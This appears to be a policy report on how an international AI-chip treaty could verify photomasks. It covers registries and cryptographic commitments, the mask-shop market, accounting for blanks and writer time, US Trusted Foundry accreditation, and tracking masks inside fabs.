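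Cryptography offers another way to hide the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A state could use this system to prove that its records of individual warheads comply with a treaty. A fab could similarly prove that its registered designs stayed within a limit on multipliers. Proving that the mask team made its corrections properly would be much harder, because the corrections already take an enormous amount of computing, and proving a calculation usually takes far more computing than doing it. A proof would also apply only to the records, so inspectors would still have to compare them with the real plates.

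Commitments also have a long-term risk, because hash functions can become unsafe. If someone finds a way to create two files with the same hash, a designer could register a harmless layout and a forbidden one under a single commitment. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does. Each side could then choose a function it trusts. They also suggest renewing the commitments if the functions in use come into doubt, which is another reason to make sure designers keep their files.

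Finally, the treaty has to say what happens when a designer refuses to open a tile. Some refusals would be honest, since a company might fear that an inspector will pass its secrets to a competitor. The treaty could let the designer show the tile to inspectors from a neutral country, or only to the sealed computer. If the designer refuses these options too, the fab should have to stop using the mask until the dispute is settled. Otherwise a cheater could hide a violation by refusing to open the tile that contains it.

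## Recording masks where they are made

Inspectors can compare a mask with its registry entry only if somebody shows them the mask. To find out whether other masks exist, they need to go to the mask shop. The shop keeps separate records of its blanks, writing jobs and inspections, and it would have to falsify all of them consistently to hide a mask. That is harder when another company keeps some of the records, so it matters who owns the shop.

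### Who makes the masks

A captive mask shop belongs to a chipmaker and mainly supplies that company's own fabs, while a merchant mask shop sells to many chipmakers. Guanshi Technology (2026), a Chinese company building a merchant shop in Ningbo, said in a reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange that Intel, Samsung, TSMC and SMIC make most of their masks for processes below 28 nm themselves, because the work is difficult and highly confidential. TSMC and SMIC now buy some masks for older processes from merchants.

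Three companies dominate the merchant photomask market. In 2023 Tekscend Photomask of Japan (then Toppan Photomask) had 38 percent of merchant sales, Photronics 32 percent and Dai Nippon Printing 14 percent. Guanshi says all three already mass-produce masks for 5- and 3-nanometre processes and can supply EUV masks. This may overstate Photronics' capabilities, because the company describes EUV and processes of 7 nanometres and below as the focus of its research.

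Captive shops make about 65 percent of masks by value, according to undated figures that Guanshi attributes to SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. SEMI's *Renaissance in the Photomask Market* (2019) put the captive share at 65 percent in 2017 and 64 percent in 2018, so either the split has hardly changed or Guanshi is repeating an old number. Photronics says work has recently been moving towards merchant shops.

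The true captive share could be higher. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025), the moderator asked whether SEMI's figure of $5.561 billion for all mask sales in 2024 was too low. Chan-Uk Jeon, Tekscend's chief technology officer and a former manager of a captive shop, thought it somewhat understated the captive side. He said that captive shops make most EUV masks and that nobody knows what the most advanced ones would cost. Harry Levinson put the price of an EUV mask at about six times that of a DUV mask. Merchants therefore probably make more than 35 percent of the world's masks by number, but a much smaller share of the masks for leading AI chips.

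Nobody publishes a complete count of the masks made each year. The best public data come from anonymous surveys of mask makers by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, and the latest survey appears to be from 2020. In it, ten makers reported 558,834 masks in a year, about 7 percent fewer than in the 2019 survey. Semiconductor Engineering's *2019-2020 Mask Maker Survey Results* notes that the two surveys covered different companies, so the totals don't show that output fell. A treaty would have to require every mask shop to report under its own name.

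Inspectors could concentrate on electron-beam writers, which are a minority of the mask-writing machines. An advanced mask set includes some coarse layers that a laser can write, but the set is useless without its fine layers, which need an electron beam. Lasers wrote 74 percent of the masks in the 2018 survey, according to a summary in the SPIE Digital Library, and Willis says they still typically write the majority.

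SMIC's is the only captive mask shop in China that matters greatly for AI chips. China also has a growing number of merchant mask makers, but they are well behind SMIC's shop. The table draws on Guanshi's account of its competitors and a similar reply to the exchange for Newway Photomask (2026).

| Chinese mask shop | Owner | Most advanced masks reported |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Captive | Below 28 nm |
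| Guanshi | Independent | Some 65 nm production; testing 55 nm; installing 28 nm equipment |
| Disi | Controlled by a chipmaker, China Resources Microelectronics | 40 nm line opened in 2024 |
| Luxin | Affiliate of Newway | In production; aiming for 28–130 nm |
| Longtu | Independent | 130 nm; introducing 90 nm |
| Newway | Independent | 180 nm; small batches at 130 nm |
| Qingyi | Independent | 180 nm |

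Guanshi also says Chinese companies supply only about 10 percent of the masks China uses for chips, and 3 percent of the high-end ones. These percentages probably leave out captive shops, since SMIC makes its own masks. If so, foreign merchants could tell inspectors about nearly all the advanced masks that Chinese chipmakers buy. Inspectors would still need access to SMIC's mask shop.

### What a second company's records add

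If a fab orders a secret mask set from a merchant, the order, invoice and delivery appear in books that the fab does not control. Inspectors could compare the merchant's shipments with the fab's receipts and with the registry, and any mask missing from one of the lists would need an explanation. The merchant would also know who sent the design data. Guanshi argues that chip designers prefer merchants because an independent shop keeps their layout files away from the fab.

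This protection is weaker if the merchant depends on the fab. Photronics had about 636 customers in fiscal 2025, but five of them provided half its revenue. A large customer could press a merchant to hide an order, and a government could instruct both companies to lie. Some merchants also belong to chipmakers, as Disi does, and captive shops occasionally sell masks to outsiders. The registry should therefore record who owns each shop instead of relying on the labels "merchant" and "captive".

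A merchant's records may also cover only part of a mask set, because most of Photronics' customers use more than one supplier. The shop that sells a mask may not have made it. In the last three months of 2025, Newway bought about a million yuan's worth of masks from Luxin, mainly for critical layers that its own customers needed. Inspectors who relied on Newway's invoices for those masks would check the wrong writing machine, so each registry entry should name both the seller and the shop that wrote the mask.

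At a captive shop, one company controls the records of both masks and wafers. If it also designs the chip, as Intel often does, it controls everything from layout file to finished product. Foundries are easier to check because most of their designs come from outside customers, and inspectors could compare those customers' tape-out records with the mask shop's. But a state could set up a design company to provide false records, or the foundry could secretly make extra masks from a genuine customer's file.

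Captive shops make most of the fine-layer masks for AI chips, so inspectors would have the least access to a second company's records for the masks they most needed to check. There are few such shops, which partly makes up for this. Stationing inspectors permanently at SMIC's or TSMC's would cost very little compared with running a fab. Inspectors could also get evidence from the companies that supply blanks and maintain the machines, though chipmakers are bringing some of this work in-house too. Jim Wiley, one of the 2025 panelists, said TSMC was converting an old fab to make its own EUV pellicle membranes, which would leave inspectors without a supplier's count of them.

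### Balancing blanks and machine time

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves or stays there. The same calculation works for a mask shop:

opening stock + blanks received = finished masks + rejects + test masks + closing stock

Suppose a shop starts the year with 200 EUV blanks, receives 1,000 and ends with 150, including half-finished plates. It has used 1,050, and it declares 940 finished masks, 90 rejects and 20 test masks. The numbers add up, but they would also add up if 14 of the "rejects" were good masks that the shop had secretly sent to a fab. Inspectors would discover this only by counting the plates in the scrap store and finding 76 instead of 90.

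Blanks are easier to account for than uranium powder because they come in whole units. If the supplier engraved a serial number on each one, inspectors could follow individual plates instead of relying on totals. The number would have to survive recycling, because a shop can strip the resist from an unetched plate and reuse the plate, and old quartz plates can get a new coating. A recycled plate would not appear in the supplier's sales figures, so the shop would have to declare it as a new blank under its old number.

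The writing machines provide a second check. At the 2020 survey's average of 12.14 hours per mask, a multi-beam writer that runs 80 percent of the time can make 365 × 24 × 0.8 / 12.14, or about 577 masks a year. Newer machines may be faster. Tekscend Photomask (2024) says the multi-beam writer it installed in Dresden takes 7 to 12 hours for complex designs that previously took several days, which would allow 584 to 1,001 masks a year. These times come from an announcement by the machine's buyer and its maker, so inspectors should measure each machine's speed themselves.

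Capacity estimates are too rough to reveal a secret mask set. Writing 14 EUV masks, the highest number assumed earlier for one set, takes 170 hours. A mask writer that is out of use 20 percent of the time has 1,752 idle hours a year, enough to write ten such sets. Inspectors therefore need a log of every writing job and independent evidence that the machine was idle when the shop said it was. A sealed recorder on the cable that carries pattern data to the machine would provide better evidence than a power meter, because the machine also uses power during maintenance.

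Job logs from multi-beam writers should be fairly easy to interpret because, according to Willis, these machines can print any shape in the same time. A job that ran for twice the expected time would stand out. On older single-beam machines, write time depends on the pattern. Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative survey shows rising optimism in EUV lithography, multi-beam technology* reported in 2015 that the average mask took 9.6 hours to write and the slowest took 72. A 72-hour log entry on a single-beam machine could therefore be one very complex mask or several simpler ones.

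Inspection machines keep a third set of records, and a cheating mask shop would find it hard to skip inspection. Mask makers reported a yield of 91 percent for EUV masks in 2020 and about 94 percent for all masks in 2019. If each mask in a set of 80 had an independent 94 percent chance of being good, the chance that all of them were good would be 0.94^80, or less than 1 percent. The fab could instead print trial wafers and look for defects that repeat in every exposure field, but this would use scanner time and leave suspicious wafers behind. Most cheaters would probably prefer to inspect the masks and falsify the log.

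Checking these records need not delay production. Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019) reported an average turnaround of 11 days for masks in the 7-nanometre generation. A mask spends most of that time being processed, inspected or repaired, or waiting in a queue. Inspectors could examine it during one of the waits, before the shop mounts the pellicle.

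### Hiding masks among rejects, tests and copies

The simplest way to hide an extra set of masks is to report them as rejects. In the example above, moving 14 masks into the reject column lowers the apparent yield from 92.6 to 91.3 percent. A change of 1.3 points would not stand out, because the average EUV yield in the surveys rose from 74 to 91 percent in one year, partly because different companies took part. The shop should have to keep every rejected plate until an inspector has checked its serial number. The inspector should also compare the plate's pattern with the data for the failed job. Otherwise, the shop could write a forbidden mask and leave a worthless plate with a copied serial number in its place.

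Test masks are harder to judge because they have no customer. Shops write them to tune their machines, and fabs use them to develop new processes. Many carry only simple lines and shapes, which an inspector could easily tell from a processor, but some contain working memories and small circuits. The safest rule is to register test masks the same way as production masks. The screening computer described earlier could then check their data for large arrays of multipliers, and the shop would have to account for any test mask that left the building. The public survey summaries don't include the number of test masks, so the extra work is hard to estimate.

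Back-up copies carry exactly the same pattern as a registered mask, so neither screening nor tile checks will reveal an illicit one. Back-ups also have a legitimate use. Levinson said fabs need several EUV masks for the same layer because each has to go out of service for cleaning and requalification, and because EUV masks don't last long. Over several months, a mask shop could make one more copy of each layer than the fab needs, then send the complete second set to an undeclared fab running the same process.

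Each copy therefore needs its own registry entry and serial number, and inspectors should check which masks in the whole set have been copied. Spare EUV masks are normal, but DUV masks last longer, so spares of every DUV mask as well would be more suspicious unless the chip was in very high production or the company had declared a second fab for it. Even then, the entry should record where each copy is.

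Inspectors could thus easily miss an extra mask set in a shop's annual totals, but not if they tracked individual plates and compared them with complete machine logs. The remaining risk is that the shop tampers with the logs and obtains the blanks from a source they don't know about.

### The suppliers behind the mask shops

Few companies make the blanks and machines needed for EUV masks:

| Product | Main suppliers |
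|---|---|
| EUV blanks | Hoya and AGC (Japan) |
| Multi-beam writers | IMS Nanofabrication (Austria), NuFlare (Japan) |
| Inspection with EUV light | Lasertec (Japan) |
| Other advanced mask inspection | KLA (United States), Lasertec |

These companies could tell inspectors how many blanks each shop had bought and where every advanced machine was. Multi-beam writers are especially worth tracking, because 95 percent of respondents to the survey by Fujimura and Willis agreed that EUV masks need them. It would be easier to list the machines soon, because their number is likely to grow. Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market* (2025) reported that 88 percent of respondents expected purchases to rise over the next three years.

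Some suppliers are not independent of their customers. Intel bought IMS in 2015 and sold a small stake to TSMC in 2023, so two of the chipmakers under inspection would partly own a company whose records inspectors relied on. Hoya also competes with Photronics in finished masks, so inspectors would have to check the blanks Hoya used itself. Most of the suppliers are in Japan, which would have to join the treaty or at least let its companies report. China might object that its rivals' allies controlled the evidence.

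Supplier records are less useful for DUV masks. According to Newway's filing, Japanese and South Korean companies dominate medium- and high-end quartz blanks of the size used for chips, but several Chinese projects are under way to replace them. Any state could also stockpile blanks before the treaty took effect. On the treaty's first day, inspectors would need an inventory of all blanks, including those in warehouses, which they could check against suppliers' earlier sales.

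### Secret and foreign mask shops

A state that could not deceive inspectors at its declared mask shops might build a secret one. Guanshi's timetable suggests how long this could take. The company started building its mask shop in October 2023, received its first electron-beam writer in July 2024 and was sending samples to customers by October 2024. By March 2025 its 55-nanometre masks had passed a customer's tests. The subsidiary that runs the shop had 125 employees at the end of 2025, and the project is expected to cost 1.93 billion yuan, far less than an advanced fab. Two of the shop's leading staff had helped to set up mask shops at both TSMC and SMIC, so a secret shop could also start with experienced people.

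Satellites would be unlikely to identify such a building. Equipment orders are a better clue. Photronics says suppliers usually need a year or more to deliver some writing and inspection machines, so inspectors would have time to ask about an order from an unknown buyer, or from a declared shop with no room for the machine. Suppliers could also report unusual orders for spare parts.

This would work best against secret EUV masks. A fab without EUV scanners can use masks from older single-beam writers, many of which are already in use worldwide. These machines averaged 8.64 hours per mask in the 2019 survey. At that speed and 80 percent uptime, one machine could write a set of 100 masks in 45 days. The most complex layers would take longer, but even at an average of 24 hours per mask, the job would take just over four months. A secret mask shop could plausibly operate with one second-hand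 writer, so inspectors at the fab would have to catch its masks when they arrived.

Masks also cross borders legally in large numbers. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese chip companies placed so many orders with Toppan, Photronics and Dai Nippon Printing that the three could not keep up. Photronics has eleven plants in Taiwan, China, South Korea, the United States and Europe, so a treaty covering only its home country would miss most of them. A complete AI mask set would fit in a car, and customs officers would be unlikely to find it unless somebody declared it.

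If a declared fab wants to use masks from a shop outside the treaty, it could keep them under seal until inspectors have compared them with the registered data. Inspectors could use the fab's own inspection machine for this, with the safeguards described earlier, and would then be as sure of what these masks print as they are for any others. However, they would have no count of the shop's blanks or log from its mask writer, so they would not know whether the shop had made a second set. The treaty could accept this risk for phone chips and require masks for AI chips to come from monitored or accredited shops.

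### What 12-inch masks would change

TSMC and ASML aim to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031. Samsung has joined the initiative, according to ASML (2026), and Intel has promoted larger masks for more than three years. High-NA scanners will use 6-inch masks until the 12-inch masks arrive. Intel already uses these scanners for some layers of its 18A process, and its customers can either stitch two exposures together or lay out the chip to avoid stitching.

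One advantage of stitching is that it gives inspectors a clue to a chip's size. A High-NA exposure covers at most 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², so a pair of masks for the two halves of a layer is a sign of a very large chip. Phone processors are much smaller and don't need stitching. HotHardware's *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* gives AI accelerators as the example of chips that have to be split. With 12-inch masks, this clue would disappear, and inspectors would have to get the chip's size from the layout file or the plate itself.

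The number of plates would also change, because one 12-inch mask would replace two 6-inch ones for each stitched layer. Its pattern would have twice the area of each smaller one and take about twice as long to write at the same speed. Inspectors would have to adjust the expected ratio of blanks to machine time, or a shop that switched to the larger format would seem to be making too few masks for its writing hours. Each missing blank would matter more, because it could carry a full layer of a large processor.

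The best opportunity to add recordkeeping is in the machines. Existing writers and inspection tools are built for 6-inch plates, so the new format needs new or heavily modified ones, along with new blanks and carrying cases. If states agreed on a registry before suppliers settled the designs, the inspectorate could ask for engraved serial numbers, sealed job recorders and cases that detect opening. Adding these to equipment already in use would be more expensive and easier to resist.

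The benefit would still be limited to a few layers at the most advanced fabs. DUV scanners and current EUV scanners will keep using 6-inch masks, so even a chip with some 12-inch masks would need many 6-inch ones. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it would be unaffected. If the treaty required recorders only on 12-inch equipment, it would cover TSMC, Samsung and Intel but not China's most important mask shop.

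## Accrediting mask and chip suppliers

A treaty that required masks for AI chips to come from approved shops would need a body to accredit them. The United States has approved chip and mask makers for its own weapons for more than twenty years through the Trusted Foundry Program. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Department of Defense agency, runs the program and accredits the suppliers. The program is a useful example of a government vouching for mask makers, but it assumes that the supplier's government wants the chips to be what the supplier says they are.

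### Why the Pentagon began accrediting suppliers

In 2003 an advisory task force concluded that the department had no overall vision of its future chip needs, according to 2015 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives. In October 2003 the department issued a strategy that made trust a minimum requirement. According to DMEA's *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program*, guidance from January 2004 called for the most critical military systems to use only trusted foundries for their custom chips.

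The department feared theft as well as sabotage. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from a working group of US defence and chip companies, describes how an adversary could use a design file leaked from a fab to copy the chip, to alter the design and secretly return it to the fab, or to learn enough to defeat the weapon that uses the chip. The adversary in these cases is an outsider, perhaps helped by a disloyal employee, and the fab's owner and the US government are on the customer's side.

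The current rule, quoted in DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, requires accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or adapted for a specific military use, and only in certain systems. Most chips in US weapons are ordinary commercial products. The Defense Department buys most of its chips outside the trusted supply chain, according to Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023).

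### Which suppliers and processes the program covers

DMEA accredits each site for particular services, so a company can be trusted to design a chip without being trusted to make it. The services cover every step from design to finished chip:

| Accredited service | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| Design | Produces the layout file |
| Broker | Orders services from other suppliers for the customer |
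| Aggregation | Combines several customers' designs into one production run |
| Mask data parsing | Prepares design data for the mask writer |
| Mask manufacturing | Writes, inspects and repairs the masks |
| Foundry | Prints and processes the wafers |
| Post-processing | Treats finished wafers before packaging |
| Packaging and assembly | Cuts the wafers and packages the chips |
| Test | Checks that the chips work |

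*Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023) gives the most detailed recent count. In September 2023 the program had 83 suppliers, only slightly more than the 78 it had in 2016. They included 16 foundries and held 193 accreditations for individual services.

Very few of these suppliers make masks. In October 2017 only two sites were accredited to do so: Photronics' in Allen, Texas, and GlobalFoundries' near Burlington, Vermont. Two years later GlobalFoundries agreed to have the Japanese-owned company Toppan supply the masks it had been making in Vermont. Evertiq (2019) reported that Toppan would acquire some of the Vermont shop's assets and that advanced mask tools would go to a joint venture in Dresden. An ordinary business deal thus moved mask-making equipment from an accredited American site to Germany.

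Photronics has since expanded its American capacity with a multi-beam mask writer in Boise, Idaho, which it said would support both "U.S. Government Trusted" and commercial work (Photronics, 2025). It also runs mask shops in China, which shows why DMEA has to accredit sites instead of whole companies.

The accredited foundries are well behind the leading edge. In 2017 the finest process in the program was GlobalFoundries' 32-nanometre one, and no other supplier offered better than 90 nm. DMEA later accredited GlobalFoundries' fab in Malta, New York. According to an official quoted by Electronics360, this gave the department the most advanced custom-chip process of any accredited supplier. GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018, and the finest one at Malta is 12 nm. A chip like Nvidia's H100 needs a process several generations newer, so DMEA has little public record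 of accrediting the kind of fab that matters most for an AI treaty.

### What a supplier has to show

Applicants need cleared buildings and staff, process controls, and systems for managing quality and tracking product changes. They also need a written chain-of-custody plan and must undergo internal and external audits, according to Chesebrough (2024), who does outreach for the program under contract. DMEA audits the procedures, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects the site and its security, according to the trade publisher I-Connect007.

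NDIA says the strictest level, Category 1A, essentially requires a secret-level facility clearance, which rules out most foreign fabs. A lower level, Category 1B, has allowed brokers to place unclassified work.

Chain of custody is the part of the program most like a mask registry. Chesebrough's 2023 slides describe documents that follow materials and components through acquisition, transfer, handling and disposal. Suppliers also log materials and personnel and keep materials within someone's line of sight. If a shop does this properly, an employee can't secretly remove a mask from storage, because the removal would have to go both unlogged and unseen by a colleague.

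The program also tries to limit how often design data leaves a trusted site. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Hays, 2017) describes the ideal case, in which the customer sends its layout file to a single trusted facility. That facility prepares the data, makes the masks and prints the wafers, so neither the mask data nor the masks have to leave it.

Many fabs buy masks from outside, which adds two handovers. At GlobalFoundries, the fab checks the customer's design against its manufacturing rules and makes the optical corrections. It can then send the validated data to a mask house, which returns the finished mask set (Muldavin 2021). Hays concludes that even if the mask house is trusted, the design could leak at several points if the fab is not. The fab sees the layout file before the mask house does, and it handles the masks and wafers afterwards.

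An inspectorate would have the same problem if it accredited only mask shops. An honest mask shop writes the data that the fab sends, so a dishonest fab could have an accredited shop make a forbidden mask. To prevent this, the shop would need to check each job against the registry and refuse to write any mask whose data didn't match a registered commitment.

Accreditation covers how a supplier handles trusted orders, not all the work done at its site. Many accredited suppliers also run an ordinary commercial line, and customers have to ask for the trusted one. Chesebrough lists commercial, export-controlled and trusted versions of GlobalFoundries' processes. This suits a military customer who cares only about its own chips, but a treaty inspector would care most about the orders for which nobody requested trusted handling.

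### Renewing and losing accreditation

A supplier's accreditation lasts for a limited time. DMEA's *Accreditation of Trust* (2018), a certificate for the defence company BAE Systems, took effect in January 2018 and came up for renewal two years later. It lists each accredited service with its category.

A change of owner can also require a new accreditation. SkyWater's fab in Minnesota first gained Category 1A status in 2010, and DMEA accredited it again when SkyWater was founded in 2017, according to Defense and Munitions. The fab in East Fishkill, New York, was in the program under GlobalFoundries in 2017, and DMEA accredited it under its new owner, onsemi, in 2024.

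DMEA's program page does not explain how a supplier would lose its accreditation between renewals. This may not matter much to a military buyer, which can stop placing orders. A treaty would need a published procedure for withdrawing accreditation, with deadlines and a right of appeal, because a supplier's loss of accreditation could cut off a fab's supply of masks, and the fab's government would probably contest the decision.

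Two years between renewals is also too long for a treaty. At the average writing speed used earlier, a single multi-beam machine could make more than 1,100 masks in that time. Accreditation can establish that a shop has good procedures and working recorders, but inspectors would still have to read the records between renewals.

### Small orders and old processes

The program's main weakness is that the Pentagon is a small customer. Government buyers account for about 2 percent of world chip demand, according to industry figures that Chesebrough cites. The congressional watchdog GAO warned in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) that rising fab costs and the industry's move abroad made the Pentagon's access to leading-edge trusted chips uncertain. It noted that a leading-edge fab can cost several billion dollars a year.

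The department also depended on one supplier for its best chips. For the program's first ten years, only IBM offered it standard logic processes finer than 90 nm. IBM then handed its chip business to the foreign-owned company GlobalFoundries, which became the department's sole provider (Federal News Network, 2015). The department kept its access by getting GlobalFoundries to run the former IBM operation through a US subsidiary. It has since increased its reliance on the company with a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion (Munoz, 2023).

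A 2017 NDIA paper warned that the lack of advanced trusted fabs would lead to more and more waivers of the accreditation rule. Some of the companies behind the paper were accredited suppliers, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the program's faults, although defence contractors stood to gain from looser rules. The National Academies reached a similar view in 2024, finding that the department could not maintain leading-edge fabs for its small and varied orders and that leading chip companies sometimes avoid its business.

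A treaty would change these incentives. Nvidia or TSMC can turn down a military contract, but neither could ignore accreditation if a fab needed it to make any advanced chips. The inspectorate would also cover a fab's main business instead of a small sideline. Leading companies would be much easier to bring in, but delays in accreditation would hold up a large share of the world's chip supply.

### From trusted suppliers to evidence

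The department has responded by accepting other kinds of assurance. NDIA recommended three levels of trust, based on how much harm a compromised chip could do and how serious the threat was. The contractor for each custom chip would have to submit a plan for reaching the required level, but it could use an unaccredited fab if other protections were good enough.

The working group studied several such protections. A designer can divide a chip into parts and send only the sensitive ones to a trusted foundry, or disguise what the circuits do. In split fabrication, one fab makes the transistors and another adds the wiring, so an untrusted fab never receives the whole design. Hays saw no near-term prospect of splitting work between an advanced untrusted fab and an older trusted one, partly because the two would have to align their masks and share process information.

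The alternative was to compare finished chips with their design files. Hays estimated that stripping and imaging a 14-nanometre chip measuring 5 by 5 mm would cost about $200,000. At the same cost per square millimetre, a full-field AI processor would cost nearly $7 million, so this could only be an occasional check.

The Department of Defense's current policy is the instruction *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, which took effect in June 2025. It defines "evidence-based assurance" as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence supported by data. The evidence can include test results, a chip's security features, measures against counterfeits, a strategy for managing other companies' intellectual property, and the use of an accredited supplier.

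The instruction lets each part of the department meet its needs by using accredited suppliers, relying on evidence-based assurance, or adopting another risk-based method that its own head has approved. Custom chips should still come from accredited suppliers "when available". This appears to remain the policy in October 2026, so the newer approach supplements accreditation rather than replacing it.

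Some specialists want to go further. In a 2022 presentation, Chesebrough suggested adding "zero trust" principles from computer security, which treat threats as always present, inside and outside a system, and require every transaction to be verified. Pattengale (2023), in *Microelectronics that are continuously verifiable by their users…as inspired by cryptography*, points out that users currently have to trust the manufacturer and its whole supply chain, while the manufacturer has to trust others such as the mask shop. He wants users to be able to check chips themselves, continuously. His slides present a research agenda, not a working system, but their starting point is much closer to a treaty inspector's than the Trusted Foundry Program's is.

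### When the supplier's government is a suspect

Under a treaty, the security clearances would lose most of their value. A clearance is evidence that an employee is unlikely to work for a rival of the US, but China would also need to know whether that employee would help the US government cheat, and a loyal employee might be more willing to do so. The US would have the same problem with Chinese clearances at SMIC.

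The secrecy rules could even hinder inspections. The program protects designs from anyone who might reverse-engineer them, including treaty inspectors from a rival state. A state could refuse access to a mask room by claiming that it contained classified work. The treaty would need to settle this in advance, for example by requiring military masks to go through the same sealed comparison as commercial ones.

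The accrediting body would also have to be independent of the suppliers. In 2017 DMEA was an accredited foundry and design house, so it was vouching for its own work. This is tolerable when the buyer and the accreditor belong to the same government, but rival states would not accept it. An inspectorate should therefore not make or sell chips. Teams from several countries could jointly conduct the treaty's audits.

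The third option in the 2025 instruction, which lets a US military service approve its own risk-based method, would be especially dangerous to copy in a treaty. The service bears much of the risk if its method fails, whereas a state that exempted its own fab would pass the risk to its rivals. Any exemption would therefore need the inspectorate's consent and extra checks to replace the missing accreditation.

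Chain-of-custody records would remain the most useful after the change, provided inspectors could compare them with something the supplier didn't control, such as the blank maker's serial numbers. The program accredits each service separately, which would help because it identifies who handed the data or the mask to whom.

Accreditation by site would also carry over, as long as it covered every production line at the site. The Vermont sale suggests that the inspectorate should accredit individual mask writers as well as buildings, and require notice before anyone sells or moves a mask writer. A new owner should have to apply again, as SkyWater did.

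Outside staff could partly replace clearances. DMEA reports that IBM has gained accreditation to provide "embedded security services" for an advanced chipmaker in the United States. Inspectors stationed permanently at a mask shop could similarly control the storage room and witness transfers. They would be harder to deceive than visiting auditors, though the host state could still pressure them or restrict where they went.

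Following the evidence-based approach, inspectors could treat a mask shop's accreditation as one reason to check its masks less often, while still comparing a random sample with the registered data. Every mask from an unaccredited shop would need a full comparison before use. The sample from accredited shops would have to be large enough to catch a substituted AI mask set, because a state planning to cheat would have a strong reason to get its best mask shop accredited first.

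## Tracking masks in the fab and finding unregistered ones

A fab can buy approved masks from an accredited shop and still print with different ones. To rule this out, inspectors need to know which masks are in the building and which ones the scanners load. Fabs already track both, because a mix-up can spoil whole batches of wafers before anyone notices. But the operator controls nearly all of these records, and each mask is identified in them by a label that a cheater can copy.

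### From the store to the scanner

A production mask carries a machine-readable code near its edge, outside the circuit pattern. The trade association SEMI publishes a standard, T11, for marking ordinary masks with a Data Matrix, a small square grid of light and dark cells. SEMI's T16 does the same for EUV masks. Both standards specify the symbol's position, geometry and error-correcting code, but not the format of the data it holds. A treaty could therefore require the symbol to include a registry number, and fabs probably wouldn't have to replace their readers.

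Fabs keep masks in automated stores between jobs. Brooks' *GuardianPro-F* advertises a store for up to 2,880 masks, and Silicon Saxony's *Reticle logistics automation* describes one with room for up to 3,000 pods, the closed boxes that protect masks from dust. Two such stores could hold all the masks of a large fab.

Suppose the fab plans to print one wiring layer of a phone chip. Its production software reserves that layer's mask for a lot, a batch of wafers that travel together. The store releases the mask in a pod with its own electronic tag, and an overhead vehicle or mobile robot carries the pod to a scanner. The scanner takes out the mask and reads its code.

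The machine also uses the code to correct for flaws in that mask. *Reticle specific compensations to meet production overlay requirements for 64 MB* (Rogoff, Hong and colleagues, 1994) describes a stepper, an older type of lithography machine, that looks up each mask's code and adjusts for the mask's errors in magnification, rotation and position.

If the code doesn't match the job, the machine stops. UCSB Nanofab Wiki's *ASML 5500*, a help page from a university research fab in California, tells users who have mistyped a mask's name to abort the job, copy the right name from the machine's list and correct the entry. The check catches accidental mismatches, but it would not stop an operator who wanted to load the wrong mask, since the operator can also edit the job.

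After the exposure, the fab can link the mask to the wafers it printed. *Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history* (Haskins and Xia, 2007), a patent owned by the chipmaker AMD, describes a database that records which scanner used a mask, on which wafers and with what settings. It also stores the mask's cleaning and inspection history. Inspectors would want such a database because it shows how many wafers each mask has exposed. The patent doesn't prove that every fab keeps one, but the treaty could require it.

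### What the fab records and who controls it

SEMI's E109 standard governs the messages about masks that the fab's central computer exchanges with its scanners, inspection machines and stores. These messages cover the identity and movements of pods and masks, and each mask's inspection, qualification and amount of use. *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, a guide from a company that sells software for it, adds that machines report when a mask is allocated to a lot and when a mask location is occupied. According to the guide, fabs that process 300 mm wafers require E109 on all equipment that handles masks.

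An inspectorate could therefore request the same data from fabs in different countries. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E109* explains that E109 follows the same principles as the standards for tracking wafers and their carriers, so the inspectorate could also compare the mask messages with the wafer records. But E109 covers communication between machines and the fab's computer, both of which belong to the operator.

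| Step | What the fab can record | What the registry would add | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Mask name, date, user | Registry number, check of the package's seal | Mask shop |
| Storage | Location, retrievals | Regular inventory | Nobody |
| Transport | Pod name, departure and arrival | Alert if a mask leaves the lithography area | Nobody |
| Loading | Mask name, scanner, lot | Separate reading of the code | Nobody |
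| Exposure | Wafers printed, settings | Running total for each mask | Nobody |
| Outside cleaning or repair | Departure and return | Advance notice, sealed package | Repair company |

The operator alone controls the four steps in the middle, the ones that would reveal a secret run. The fab's software may also let staff change the evidence. *Reticle Management System* (Wiesler and Mariano, 2006) describes a database with three levels of access, in which maintenance staff at the middle level can "alter some information". This is sensible in a factory, where someone has to correct mistakes, but under a treaty the fab should have to send each message to the inspectorate as it occurs, so that a later correction appears as a second entry.

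Inspectors would also need the messages themselves, not just a copy of the database. Many of the fields that Wiesler and Mariano list record only a total or the latest event, such as the number of times a mask has left the store or the last person to retrieve it. If an operator took out a mask on Monday for a secret run and again on Friday for a legitimate one, the database would show the date and user only for Friday's retrieval.

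### Why a label proves so little

According to UCSB Nanofab Wiki's *ASML 5500 Mask Making Guidelines*, the customer chooses up to twelve characters for a mask's code, the mask shop writes them on the plate, and the customer types the same characters into the scanner's job. A commercial fab's system is more elaborate, but there too, the code only identifies the plate and doesn't depend on the pattern.

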